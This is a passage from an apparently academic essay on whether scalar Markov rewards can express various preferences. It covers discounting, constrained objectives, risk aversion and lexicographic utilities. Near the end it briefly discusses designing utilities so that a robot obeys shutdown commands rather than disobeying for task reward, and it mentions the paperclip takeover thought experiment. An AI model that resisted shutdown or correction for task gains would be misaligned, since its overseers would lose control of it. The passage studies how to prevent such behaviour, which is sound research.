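An owner with additive preferences may still have good reason to use a discount, because the robot might break down. If the process has a probability q of ending after a transition, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reproduce a discount γ by raising that probability to

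$$q_{\text{new}}=1-\gamma(1-q)$$

With γ = 0.9, the process has a 10% chance of stopping after each transition if nothing else can end it. If it already had a 20% chance of stopping after each transition, the total chance becomes 28%.

The stairs route in the parcel building has rewards of −1, −1 and 10, and a discounted return of 6.20. Suppose instead that later rewards count in full but the robot breaks down with probability 0.1 after each transition. With probability 0.1 it stops after one transition, for a return of −1. With probability 0.09 it stops after two, for a return of −2. With probability 0.81 it finishes the route, for a return of 8. The expected return is −0.1 − 0.18 + 6.48 = 6.20, the same as the discounted return.

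The two calculations agree, but they describe different preferences. One owner cares less about what happens later, while the other cares just as much but doubts that it will happen. If somebody guaranteed that the robot wouldn't break down, the first owner would still prefer the same reward sooner, but the second would be indifferent. A discount above 1 can't be explained by the chance of a breakdown, since that chance would have to be negative.

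### When only the destination counts

Path-obliviousness is stricter still. It lets one replace whole trajectories inside a comparison, including where they start, as long as the odds of each final state don't change. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the utility of any trajectory from state s to state s′ is then

$$u=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

where φ is a potential, one number for each state. (They assume that some state leads to all the others.)

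Suppose the parcel's owner gives the depot a potential of 0, the basement 2, the landing 5 and the office 8. Taking the stairs to the landing earns 5, and climbing to the office earns another 3. Going through the basement earns 2, then 3 for the ramp to the landing and 3 for the climb to the office. Both routes total 8, as does the direct lift ride. A robot that returns to where it started gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

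The original reward of −1 per move isn't path-oblivious, because it gave the three routes different totals (8, 9 and 7). An owner who wants a quick delivery therefore can't use a potential on locations. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count tennis and freestyle swimming, like chess, as path-oblivious. Swimming qualifies only if the state includes the clock, because otherwise a fast race and a slow one end in the same state.

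### Combining a patient and an impatient objective

The preferences discussed so far belong to one owner with one objective. Pitis's *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* examines what happens when an agent serves several objectives with different discounts. It grew out of a 2022 workshop paper that Pitis wrote with Duncan Bailey and Jimmy Ba.

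Suppose an agent gives work and play equal weight but discounts work by a factor of 0.9 per step and play by a factor of 0.5. In its original plan, a unit of work three steps ahead counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 and a unit of play for 0.5³ = 0.125, so work has about 5.8 times the weight of play. If the agent started afresh at that point, it would weigh them equally again, so it might abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

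Pitis illustrates the danger with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. We can illustrate such a trap with simple numbers. Suppose the agent has one job to do and plays on every other day. Doing the job is worth 4 to the work objective that day, and each day of play is worth 1 to the play objective. On Monday, its options are as follows.

| Day of the job | Work | Play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
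| Monday | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Wednesday | 3.24 | 1.75 | 4.99 |
| never | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best plan is to play on Monday and work on Tuesday. But if the agent starts afresh on Tuesday with equal weights, it faces the same table shifted by one day, so it decides to work on Wednesday. It postpones the job every day and gets the worst total in the table.

On Tuesday, an agent that remembers Monday's plan gives work a weight of 0.9 and play a weight of 0.5. Doing the job that day is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.1, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.99, so the agent does the job.

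Pitis shows that this problem is general. Even if every objective satisfies the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency and does not depend on the past, no method can combine them into a preference that has the same properties and respects unanimity for every set of discounts. Unanimity means that if one option is at least as good as another by every objective and better by at least one, the combined preference ranks it higher.

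The proof is short for two objectives. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, unanimity and the vNM axioms force the combined utility to be a weighted sum of the separate ones, with positive weights w₁ and w₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the two objectives prefer one future to another. Putting a transition first multiplies these by γ₁ and γ₂. If the combined preference has a Markov reward, it needs a single discount γ with

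$$w_1\gamma_1 d_1+w_2\gamma_2 d_2=\gamma\,(w_1d_1+w_2d_2)$$

for every pair of futures. A pair that matters only to the first objective gives γ = γ₁, and a pair that matters only to the second gives γ = γ₂. Both can hold only if the two discounts are equal.

Pitis addresses this problem by having the agent remember one factor per objective. Each factor starts at the objective's weight and is multiplied by the objective's discount at every step. The agent multiplies each objective's reward by its factor and adds the results. The combined reward is no longer Markov, but the extra memory is small. If the discounts are constant, the agent only needs to know how much time has passed.

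The remedy keeps the agent consistent by reducing the impatient objective's relative weight over time. After ten steps, work has about 357 times the weight of play. That may be acceptable if both objectives belong to one person who made the plan. If they belong to two people, the impatient person agreed to this on the first day but may object on the eleventh, and the formula doesn't specify how much weight a newcomer should get. Resetting the weights at each step would treat everyone's current wishes equally, but the agent would procrastinate.

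### People who change their plans

People often reverse their preferences as a date approaches. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) cite evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience that humans and animals discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t days away counts 1/(1 + kt) as much as an immediate one, for some positive k.

With k = 2, one apple today is worth 1 and two apples tomorrow are worth 2/3, so a hyperbolic discounter takes the one apple. But one apple in 30 days is worth 1/61 and two in 31 days are worth 2/63, so the same person plans to wait for two. When day 30 arrives, they take the one apple. Under a constant discount, adding the same delay to both options would never change the choice.

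This reversal happens because the discount isn't constant and the person measures delays anew each day. Somebody who kept measuring them from the first day would violate stationarity but would still stick to the plan and wait for the two apples, much like the agent that remembers its factors.

Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model and say that violations of it led economists to hyperbolic models. Pitis (2019) accepts that people violate discounted utility but attributes this to the limits of human reasoning. On that view, the evidence doesn't show that discounting is wrong as a standard. This explanation is fair for someone who regrets taking the one apple.

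But a group can show the same pattern even if each person in it discounts consistently. Averaging γᵗ uniformly over all discounts between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. A designer who finds hyperbolic discounting in the pooled choices of many people therefore can't conclude that any of them is inconsistent. Fitting one constant discount to those choices would misdescribe the group, even if it fitted each person reasonably well.

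### Utilities that aren't sums

Koopmans's work also led to recursive utility, in which the value of a programme depends on what happens now and on the value of the future, though the two need not be added together. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus extended this approach to lotteries that resolve over time, where people may care when they learn the result.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow is worth 4 or 0 to someone, and a function W converts tomorrow's value into today's. If she learns the result today, today's value is the average of W(4) and W(0). If she learns it tomorrow, today's value is W(2), because 2 is the average of the two outcomes. With W(v) = v², learning today gives 8 and learning tomorrow gives 4, so she prefers to know early. With W(v) = √v, learning today gives 1 and learning tomorrow gives about 1.41, so she prefers to wait. With W(v) = r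 + γv, where r is today's reward and γ is the discount factor, both give r + 2γ. Adding a reward to a discounted future therefore assumes that the timing of news has no value in itself. If a trajectory records when the news arrives, it could include a separate reward for hearing it, but she would have to care about hearing it as an event.

Kreps and Porteus changed how the present and future combine. William Haskell's *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (July 2026) lets the combination depend on the past too, as when someone's habits change what they enjoy. For tasks with a finite horizon, it works out how much of the past the agent has to remember. It treats two pasts as equivalent if they lead to the same physical state, the owner is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Under Haskell's axioms,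 this grouping gives the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. An agent that balances work and play with constant discounts could weigh its remaining options knowing only the number of days since Monday, however it had spent those days.

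## Constraints and attitudes to risk

Under the vNM axioms, the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its trajectories. Some goals instead depend on the lottery as a whole, such as those that limit its expected harm or penalize the spread of its outcomes. The preference between two trajectories can then depend on what else might have happened, which violates the independence axiom.

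In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári discusses constrained objectives, a large family of these goals that involve maximizing one expected return while keeping one or more others above a limit. His examples include a government trying to slow a virus while maintaining economic productivity, and a driverless car balancing safety, efficiency and comfort. On a narrow reading, the reward hypothesis implies that a single reward is enough for any such problem, so Szepesvári asks whether one can rewrite a constrained objective as an ordinary one.

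### Where the agent might have started

Szepesvári's answer rests on an example with two rooms and two scores, a main reward and a safety score. An agent in the right-hand room can only stay there, which earns 1 on both scores. An agent in the left-hand room can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns a main reward of 1 but a safety score of −1. The discount is 0, so only the first step counts. The expected safety score must be at least 0.

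Suppose the agent starts on the left 60% of the time. The other 40% of starts contribute 0.4 to the expected safety score, so the agent can lose up to 0.4 by moving right from the left-hand room. It should therefore move with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The best probability depends on the starting odds.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of moving right | Expected main reward | Best main reward without randomizing |
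|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent in the left-hand room can see where it is, but it still needs to know how likely it was to start somewhere else, and it may have to choose at random. Neither is necessary with an ordinary reward, because some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting point.

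Adding the safety score to the main reward with some weight λ gives a single reward, under which moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent should always move, and if λ is above 1, it should always stay. At λ = 1, moving with probability 2/3 is optimal, but so is always moving, which breaks the limit. No other reward avoids this problem, because a randomized policy can be optimal only if the actions it chooses between have equal value.

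Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three at random with equal probability, every strategy has the same average result. Equal mixing is still the right choice, because the opponent could exploit any other strategy by changing their own. Similarly, the weight λ must be able to change in response to the policy. A training program can raise λ whenever the policy breaks the limit and lower it otherwise. In a small simulation, Szepesvári finds that this works if λ changes faster than the policy. If the policy changes faster, which he says is usual in the literature, it keeps swinging between its extremes. Ordinary learning methods can therefore handle a constrained objective, but the reward they use changes during training.

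A designer might forbid randomizing because a random decision is hard to justify. But then even determining whether a deterministic policy can satisfy the limits is NP-hard. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it leaves the depot. With a constant discount, its return depends only on how many steps it takes to get back. Upper and lower limits on the return can fix that number at the total number of locations, so the robot meets them only if it visits every location exactly once per round. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

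In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) extend the negative result to a wider class of goals, which a later section discusses.

### How a limit breaks the axioms

We can find the broken axioms by looking at lotteries directly. Suppose the parcel robot can spend a morning in one of three ways, each with a main reward and a safety score:

- x, a careful delivery, scores (1, 0);
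- y, a rushed delivery along a crowded corridor, scores (4, −1);
- z, clearing ice from the front steps, scores (0, 1).

The owner wants the highest expected main reward, provided that the expected safety score is at least 0. She prefers any lottery that meets this limit to any that doesn't, so she prefers x to y.

Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot clears the ice or makes a delivery. With rushed deliveries, the expected scores are (2, 0), which meets the limit. With careful ones, they are (0.5, 0.5). The owner now prefers rushed deliveries to careful ones. This reversal violates independence, because the only change is that both options now include the same even chance of clearing the ice.

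A fixed weight on safety can't reproduce both preferences. If each safety point is worth λ, then x beats y only if 1 > 4 − λ, so λ must be above 3. But for the rushed delivery to win when the coin is involved, λ must be below 3.

To test continuity, we add a fourth option w, a partial delivery that scores (0.5, 0). The owner prefers x to w, and w to y. Continuity requires some mixture of x and y that she finds exactly as good as w. But any mixture with even a tiny chance of y has a negative expected safety score, so she finds it worse than w. The only other mixture is x itself, which she prefers to w, so her preferences violate continuity.

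Bowling and colleagues also argue that constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity. They use four trajectories with scores of (1, −1) for LL, (0, −1) for LR, (1, −1) for RL and (0, 1) for RR, where the second number is the safety score. Their independence example is correct, but their continuity example treats RR as violating the constraint, even though its safety score is positive and the independence example relies on this. The continuity example works if LR replaces RR as the worst option. An even mixture of RL and RR then has a score of (0.5, 0), and an even mixture of LR and RR has a score of (0, 0). No mixture of the first lottery with LR is exactly as good as the second lottery.

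### Sequential consistency

Someone who doubts independence may find a narrower condition harder to reject. Bowling and colleagues propose one that they call sequential consistency. Let h be a past that lottery C might produce, and let C[h → A] be the same lottery except that whenever h occurs, A follows it. Then

$$h\cdot A \succ h\cdot B \iff C[h\to A]\succ C[h\to B]$$

So what the owner wants after h should be the same whether h is certain or only possible. (The condition has to be limited to lotteries that give h some chance of occurring. Otherwise the two lotteries on the right are identical, and nobody could prefer one to the other.)

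Independence implies sequential consistency. If h has probability q, then C[h → A] is a mixture of h · A, with weight q, and whatever happens when h doesn't occur. C[h → B] shares that second part, so under independence that part can't affect the preference between C[h → A] and C[h → B].

The owner with a safety limit violates sequential consistency. Before the coin toss, she wants the robot to rush if the coin comes up tails. Once it has come up tails, a rushed delivery has an expected safety score of −1, so she wants the careful one. Her preference changes even though she has learned only that the coin came up tails, a case she had already planned for.

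The robot could stick to the original plan by still counting the safety point it would have earned if the coin had come up heads. But then people in the corridor have to put up with a rushing robot because of ice it didn't clear. Szepesvári's agent in the left-hand room is in the same position, because what it may do there depends on starts in the right-hand room that didn't happen.

### When the limit is the goal

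These violations don't prove that the owner is confused. She may want a limit on expected harm, for instance because she has to get the policy approved before anyone switches the robot on. She is submitting a lottery for approval, so it makes sense for the limit to apply to the lottery. If her goal includes such a limit, the reward hypothesis is false of that goal.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things have goals of this kind. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, but they treat a drive as a requirement to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize, because bodily variables such as temperature have lethal limits. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget".

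A lethal limit supports a different conclusion, though, because it applies to what happens in each life. An animal that overheats dies, however cool it might have been in other outcomes. A utility function that assigns a very low number to death can express this limit without breaking independence. A budget for the probability of death is a further assumption, and Hamidi and Deacon give no reason why an animal should have one that it won't exceed for any amount of food.

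Limiting an average is easier to justify when there are many robots. Suppose the owner has 1,000 of them, and each tosses its own coin to decide between a rushed delivery and clearing ice. About half will do each, so the fleet's total safety score will almost certainly be close to 0, and a limit on the expected total is nearly a limit on the total itself. But if a single toss decides for the whole fleet, the total is either 1,000 or −1,000. The expected total is still 0, so a constrained objective treats the two arrangements alike. An owner who objects to the single toss cares about the total harm in each trajectory of the fleet, and a utility can represent that.

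A limit on the probability of an accident works the same way, because a probability is the expected value of a score that is 1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 1%, a plan that has a 2% chance of an accident is unacceptable, but tossing a coin between that plan and a perfectly safe one is acceptable, because the chance of an accident before the toss is only 1%. This may satisfy a regulator who judges plans in advance. But if the coin selects the riskier plan, people face the full 2%, and the earlier 1% is a less convincing reason for the agent to go ahead.

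If the limit is zero and nothing can offset the harm, the problem with mixing disappears. A lottery then meets the limit only if every trajectory in it is harmless, so mixing in a safe option can't make a dangerous one acceptable. Continuity still fails, because no chance of harm is small enough to be acceptable. In a path-planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues show that a limit of zero produces the same route as giving safety absolute priority over cost (discussed in the next section). A looser limit or a fixed penalty allows a route through the unsafe area.

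### Penalizing variance

A designer may also want to avoid unpredictable results. One common way is to subtract a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so that a lottery's score is

$$\text{mean} - c\cdot\text{variance}$$

Bowling and colleagues describe a two-step task in which this makes the best action depend on the past. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and we assume the odds are even. It then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, so there are four deterministic rules for the second step.

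| Rule for the second step | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| repeat the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Choosing the opposite is better than always choosing 1 when 1 > 1.5 − 0.25c, which means c > 2. For any such c, the best rule depends on the past. If the state at the second step doesn't include the first reward, no Markov reward can make this rule the only optimal one, because there is always an optimal policy that doesn't depend on the past.

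According to Bowling and colleagues, the problem is a violation of temporal γ-indifference, and a larger state solves it. The larger state does solve it for the best policy. If the state includes the first reward, the designer can give 1 for choosing the opposite of that reward and 0 for repeating it, and the agent will do what she wants.

But the larger state can't recover the full ranking of policies. Suppose the agent chooses 1 after a 0 and tosses a coin after a 1. This policy produces an even mixture of the lotteries in the table's first two rows. Its total is 1 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, so the mean is 1.25, the variance is 0.1875 and the score with c = 3 is 0.6875. This score is lower than that of either lottery in the mixture. The variance penalty therefore also violates independence. Under any reward, even one that depends on the whole past, the mixture's expected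 return would lie halfway between those of the two lotteries, so it couldn't rank below both.

Comparing guaranteed totals with gambles shows the violation. Guaranteed totals have no variance, so a certain 2 is better than a certain 1. If each total is instead received with an even chance, and nothing otherwise, the preference can reverse. With c = 3, the chance of 2 scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the chance of 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. A smaller penalty causes the same reversal when the totals are larger. For totals a and b, the preference reverses whenever c(a + b) is greater than 2.

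These preferences are harder to defend than a safety limit. The agent that chooses the opposite gives up a reward of 1 whenever its first step went well, just so that the total is the same either way. Always choosing 1 never leads to a lower total and half the time leads to a higher one. Perhaps the designer wants a total of exactly 1, as when a machine needs a steady supply of parts and has nowhere to store extras. In that case, a total of 2 is a bad result, and she can give it a low utility instead of penalizing variance.

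### Risk aversion with a Markov reward

A designer can be averse to risk without violating independence. She can rank lotteries by the expected value of a function of the total reward R in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. For most such functions, the agent must remember how much reward it has already received. Suppose the function is the square root of R, and the agent can have either 1 for certain or a 40% chance of 4 and otherwise nothing. The certain reward is better if the agent has received nothing so far (1 against 0.8), but the gamble is better if it has already received 1 (about 1.49 against 1.41).

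| Total so far | 1 for certain | 40% chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √1 = 1 | 0.4 × √4 = 0.8 |
| 5 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 0.4 × √9 + 0.6 × √5 ≈ 2.54 |

An agent that starts with nothing should take the certain reward, but one that already has 5 should gamble. These preferences violate memorylessness but none of the vNM axioms, so adding the running total to the state restores memorylessness. The designer can then set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of the total.

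Exponential utility doesn't need the running total. It is

$$v(R)=1-e^{-\beta R}$$

where β is a positive number, and a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. Let r be the reward for a transition t, and let h be the trajectory that follows. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials,

$$v(t\cdot h)=\left(1-e^{-\beta r}\right)+e^{-\beta r}\,v(h)$$

This is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem. The new reward is $1-e^{-\beta r}$ and the transition-dependent discount is $e^{-\beta r}$, which lies between 0 and 1 as long as $r$ isn't negative.

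If β is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), each unit of reward halves the value of everything after it. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4. The agent prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, whose expected utility is only 3/8. In the two-step task, though, it always chooses a second reward of 1, because this adds 1/2 to its utility after a first reward of 0 and 1/4 after a first reward of 1.

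The discount here reflects caution about risk, not impatience. The utility depends only on the total, so a reward of 2 followed by 1 is exactly as good as 1 followed by 2. Someone who saw only the new reward and discount could easily mistake this caution for a preference for early rewards.

For small gambles, maximizing exponential utility is close to maximizing the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so a designer who wants a variance penalty of c can set β to 2c. The two methods differ most where the variance penalty gives strange rankings. With c = 3, the penalty ranks a fair coin toss that yields 1 or nothing below a certain outcome of nothing, while exponential utility with β = 6 ranks the toss higher.

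The drawback is that the agent's attitude to risk can't change with what it already has. Apart from the plain total, exponentials are the only continuous functions of the total for which the past never matters. Negative rewards are also a problem because they push the discount above 1. With β at 0.69, the parcel robot's reward of −1 for each move would double the weight of everything after it, which the Markov Reward Theorem doesn't allow.

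### A fair toss

Some people care about the chances themselves because they want to be fair. Suppose the parcel robot has time for one more delivery, and two offices have an equal claim to it. The owner doesn't mind which office gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi's theorem, which relies on independence.

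If she is indifferent between the offices, the independence axiom requires her to be indifferent between an even chance of each and choosing the second office outright. She isn't, so no assignment of utilities to the two deliveries matches her preferences.

The usual reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail, just as regret can be included in the outcomes of Allais's choices. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and trajectories can include that difference. If a display shows the result of the toss when the robot sets off, the owner can give a reward of 1 for delivering to the winning office and 0 for any other delivery. This reward is Markov, and her preferences satisfy all the axioms.

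In 1989, however, the economist Mark Machina rejected the assumption behind sequential consistency, that outcomes which could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant to what one should do now. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The losing child asks for another toss, arguing that the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Machina replies that the mother can refuse, since she doesn't have to ignore the risk the child has already faced. The owner with a safety limit could defend sticking to her original plan in the same way.

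For the fair toss, both views lead to tossing once and respecting the result. Redescribing the outcomes seems simpler, but it requires the trajectory to contain evidence that the toss was fair. A coin with two heads can produce the same observations as a fair coin that lands heads. And if the robot's policy picks an office at random internally, with no display, the trajectory is the same as if the owner had chosen that office herself. Redescribing a limit on expected harm in this way would require each trajectory to record how much harm could have occurred in all the others, which depends on both the environment and the policy.

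## Absolute priorities

Some owners want a stricter rule than a limit on expected harm. Suppose the parcel robot occasionally injures somebody, and its owner won't accept any extra chance of injury, however large the reward. She prefers a prompt delivery to a late one, but she prefers the late one to any gamble between a prompt delivery and an injury. No such gamble is as good to her as the late delivery, so her preferences violate continuity.

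It isn't obvious that she is being unreasonable. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, repeat a common example against continuity, in which somebody with a comfortable life refuses every gamble between an extra dollar and being tortured to death. Refusing seems at least permissible. But plenty of people would cross a busy road to pick up a dollar, even though crossing adds a tiny chance of a horrible death. They may refuse the gamble only because it is hard to imagine how small a one-in-a-trillion chance is.

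### Utilities with more than one number

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity from the vNM theorem and showed that preferences satisfy the remaining axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) if and only if a lexicographic utility represents them. Such a utility gives each trajectory a list of numbers in order of priority. A later number counts only if all the earlier ones are equal, just as the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only if the first letters match. For a lottery, one averages each number separately.

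The owner could assign (0, 10) to a prompt delivery, (0, 6) to a late one and (−1, 0) to an injury. A gamble with a 99% chance of a prompt delivery and a 1% chance of an injury has an expected value of (−0.01, 9.9). The late delivery is better whatever the second numbers are, because 0 is greater than −0.01.

An ordinary utility is unique except for its scale and zero point. A lexicographic utility allows one more change, which is to add a multiple of an earlier number to a later one. If the owner adds five times the first number to the second, an injury becomes (−1, −5). The ranking stays the same, because the second number matters only between lotteries with equal first numbers, and it changes by the same amount for both. She can't add any of the second number to the first, since a large enough reward could then outweigh a small risk. For two numbers, the permitted changes of scale are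 the triangular matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 0\\ c & b\end{pmatrix},\qquad a,b>0$$

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite list. That is correct if there are finitely many trajectories, but there are infinitely many if they can be any length. Nakamura points out in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (2000) that Hausner's axioms generally yield an infinite list.

The problem arises even for a robot that can only make deliveries. Suppose its owner prefers any chance of n + 1 deliveries, however small, to a guarantee of n. To compare two lotteries, she finds the largest n for which the chances of at least n deliveries differ, and prefers the lottery with the higher chance. Her preferences satisfy Hausner's three axioms, and also memorylessness, since an extra delivery at the start just raises every n by one. But the third delivery is infinitely more important to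 her than the second, the fourth than the third, and so on, so she has no top priority and no finite list can hold all her priorities. McCarthy and colleagues prove that every possible ordering of priorities belongs to some preferences that satisfy the three axioms.

So the general theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, which builds on Hausner's, needs the extra assumption that the list is finite. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation that covers the finite case. Nakamura gives a condition on preferences that guarantees a list of at most n numbers. In effect, the condition rules out chains of more than n priorities in which each is infinitely more important than the next.

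### Rewards and discounts for a list

Given a finite list, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* derives a formula for trajectories that looks like the one for Markov rewards:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\Gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here r(t) is a list of rewards, one for each priority, and Γ(t) is a matrix that replaces the discount. The proof is also similar. By memorylessness, u(t · h) is another lexicographic utility for the same preferences, so it must equal u(h) multiplied by a triangular matrix, plus a shift. If t ends the task, Γ(t) is zero.

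The matrix entry c lets the first number's future value affect the second number's present value. Earlier algorithms for lexicographic problems usually assumed that c is 0, which is too restrictive for safety.

To get a specific list, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First. It singles out one outcome as unsafe. For all lotteries A and B that contain no unsafe outcome, and every ε above 0,

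$$B \succ (1-\varepsilon)A+\varepsilon\,(\text{unsafe})$$

Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, so the utility needs exactly two numbers. For a safe trajectory, the first number is 0 and the second is its ordinary utility. For an unsafe one, the first is −1 and the second is 0. A lottery's first number is therefore minus its chance of an accident. This result doesn't depend on the assumption about finite lists, because the proof constructs the two numbers directly.

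Safety First compares risky lotteries only with perfectly safe ones, but independence extends its ranking to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose plan A has a 1.0% chance of an accident and an expected reward of 100, while plan B has a 0.9% chance and an expected reward of 0. The plans share a 0.9% chance of an accident. In the other 99.1% of cases, B is safe and A still has about a 0.1% chance of an accident. By Safety First, B is better in those cases, and by independence it is better overall. An owner who insists on perfect safety whenever she can have it, but will trade safety for reward when every plan has some risk, therefore violates independence.

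For an ordinary transition, the formula becomes

$$u(t\cdot h)=\big(u_1(h),\;(1+u_1(h))\,r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u_2(h)\big)$$

where r(t) and γ(t) are now single numbers, and 1 + u₁(h) is the chance that what follows is safe. Suppose the robot earns 5 now, and then has a 10% chance of an accident and otherwise earns another 20. The future is worth (−0.1, 18). With a discount of 1, the whole is worth (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 18), or (−0.1, 22.5). That is 90% of 25, so an accident cancels even the rewards that the robot has already earned.

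It follows that all accidents are equally bad. An accident after ten years of good service is no better than one on the first morning, and a bruise is as bad as a death if both count as unsafe. An owner who disagrees needs a longer list or a different axiom.

### Which policies are optimal

With a constrained objective, the best policy may have to randomize, and it may depend on where the agent could have started. A lexicographic objective avoids both problems. In Szepesvári's two-room example, an agent that puts safety first always stays in the left-hand room, whatever the starting odds.

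Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every lexicographic decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every state. One can find it by keeping only the actions in each state that are best for the first number, then solving an ordinary reward problem for the second number with the remaining actions, and so on down the list. They argue that constrained objectives lack this property because they violate independence, whereas lexicographic objectives violate only continuity.

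In their four-step illustration, an agent passes up a high reward because the route to it is more dangerous. From a different starting state, both directions are equally dangerous, and the agent goes for the reward.

Their theorem, as stated, doesn't cover the safety case that motivates it. The proof assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(t) is below 1, but Safety First sets the first entry to exactly 1, because an accident tomorrow is as bad as one today.

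The conclusion still holds if the discounts on ordinary rewards are below 1. Suppose the robot always picks an action that minimizes the lowest achievable chance of an accident. The chance that it has already had an accident, plus the lowest further chance it can expect, then stays the same at every step. The chance of an accident so far therefore never exceeds the minimum, however long the task lasts. All such policies are equally safe, so the robot chooses between them by their ordinary discounted rewards.

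### A large penalty instead

A designer might reply that she can keep a single reward and subtract a large penalty P for an accident. Plan A then scores 100 − 0.010P and plan B scores −0.009P, so B scores higher only if P exceeds 100,000. If the risks were 1.00% and 0.99%, P would have to exceed a million.

In one fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty ranks the deterministic policies that depend only on the current state just as Safety First does. There are finitely many of these policies, so there is a largest difference in reward between them and a smallest nonzero difference in risk. Any penalty above that reward difference divided by that risk difference is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

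But the designer then has to know the environment before she can choose the penalty, and no penalty works for all lotteries. For any penalty P, one lottery can offer 100 more reward than another while raising the risk by less than 100/P, so the riskier lottery wrongly ranks higher.

No other formula that gives each lottery a single number would work either. For every chance of an accident below 1, take two lotteries with that risk, one with an expected reward of 0 and the other with an expected reward of 1. The formula has to leave a gap between their numbers, and the gaps for different risks can't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so every risk needs a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be put in a list, and all the numbers between 0 and 1 can't, so there are too few fractions for all the risks.

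Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, run into the same difficulty with a robot that should shut down on command. They first give it a bonus for obeying, which must exceed anything it could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 15 outweighs one task but not two. Since the number of tasks may have no limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 2, so an obedient robot would value a good job and a bad one equally. They instead use a lexicographic utility, with obedience first and the tasks second.

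Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the weights finite. The agent has five separate utilities, including one for deference and one for its task, and large gaps between their weights imitate a strict order. The task reward has an upper limit, so it can't grow large enough to overcome those gaps. If the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly, Nayebi's theorem limits the probability of a safety violation. That is probably what a designer needs for most purposes, though it falls short of absolute priority.

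### Whether safety should always come first

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue on safety grounds against relying on a single number. They are responding to *Reward is enough*, which imagines an agent rewarded for every round pebble it collects, and which therefore learns to use tools and perhaps even founds a company. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They want agents to keep separate scores for things such as travel time, energy use and harm, so that people could see which trade-off an agent had made and adjust it.

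That is an argument for several rewards, but it doesn't establish that safety should have absolute priority. People can review and adjust trade-offs only if there are some, and giving safety absolute priority would mean never trading it off against anything else. Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic order only as an example of something a single number can't represent.

They also note that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. If three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), one of the first two has the highest sum whatever the weights. But an owner who accepts independence has little reason to want the compromise, because a coin toss between the extremes averages (5, 5), which is higher on both scores.

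A better argument for absolute priority is that it protects against mistakes about the reward. If a programming error values some delivery at 10 million, a penalty of 100,000 won't stop the robot from accepting a 50% chance of an injury to make it. Under Safety First, no error in the second number can justify any extra risk. (A cap on the reward would give much of the same protection.)

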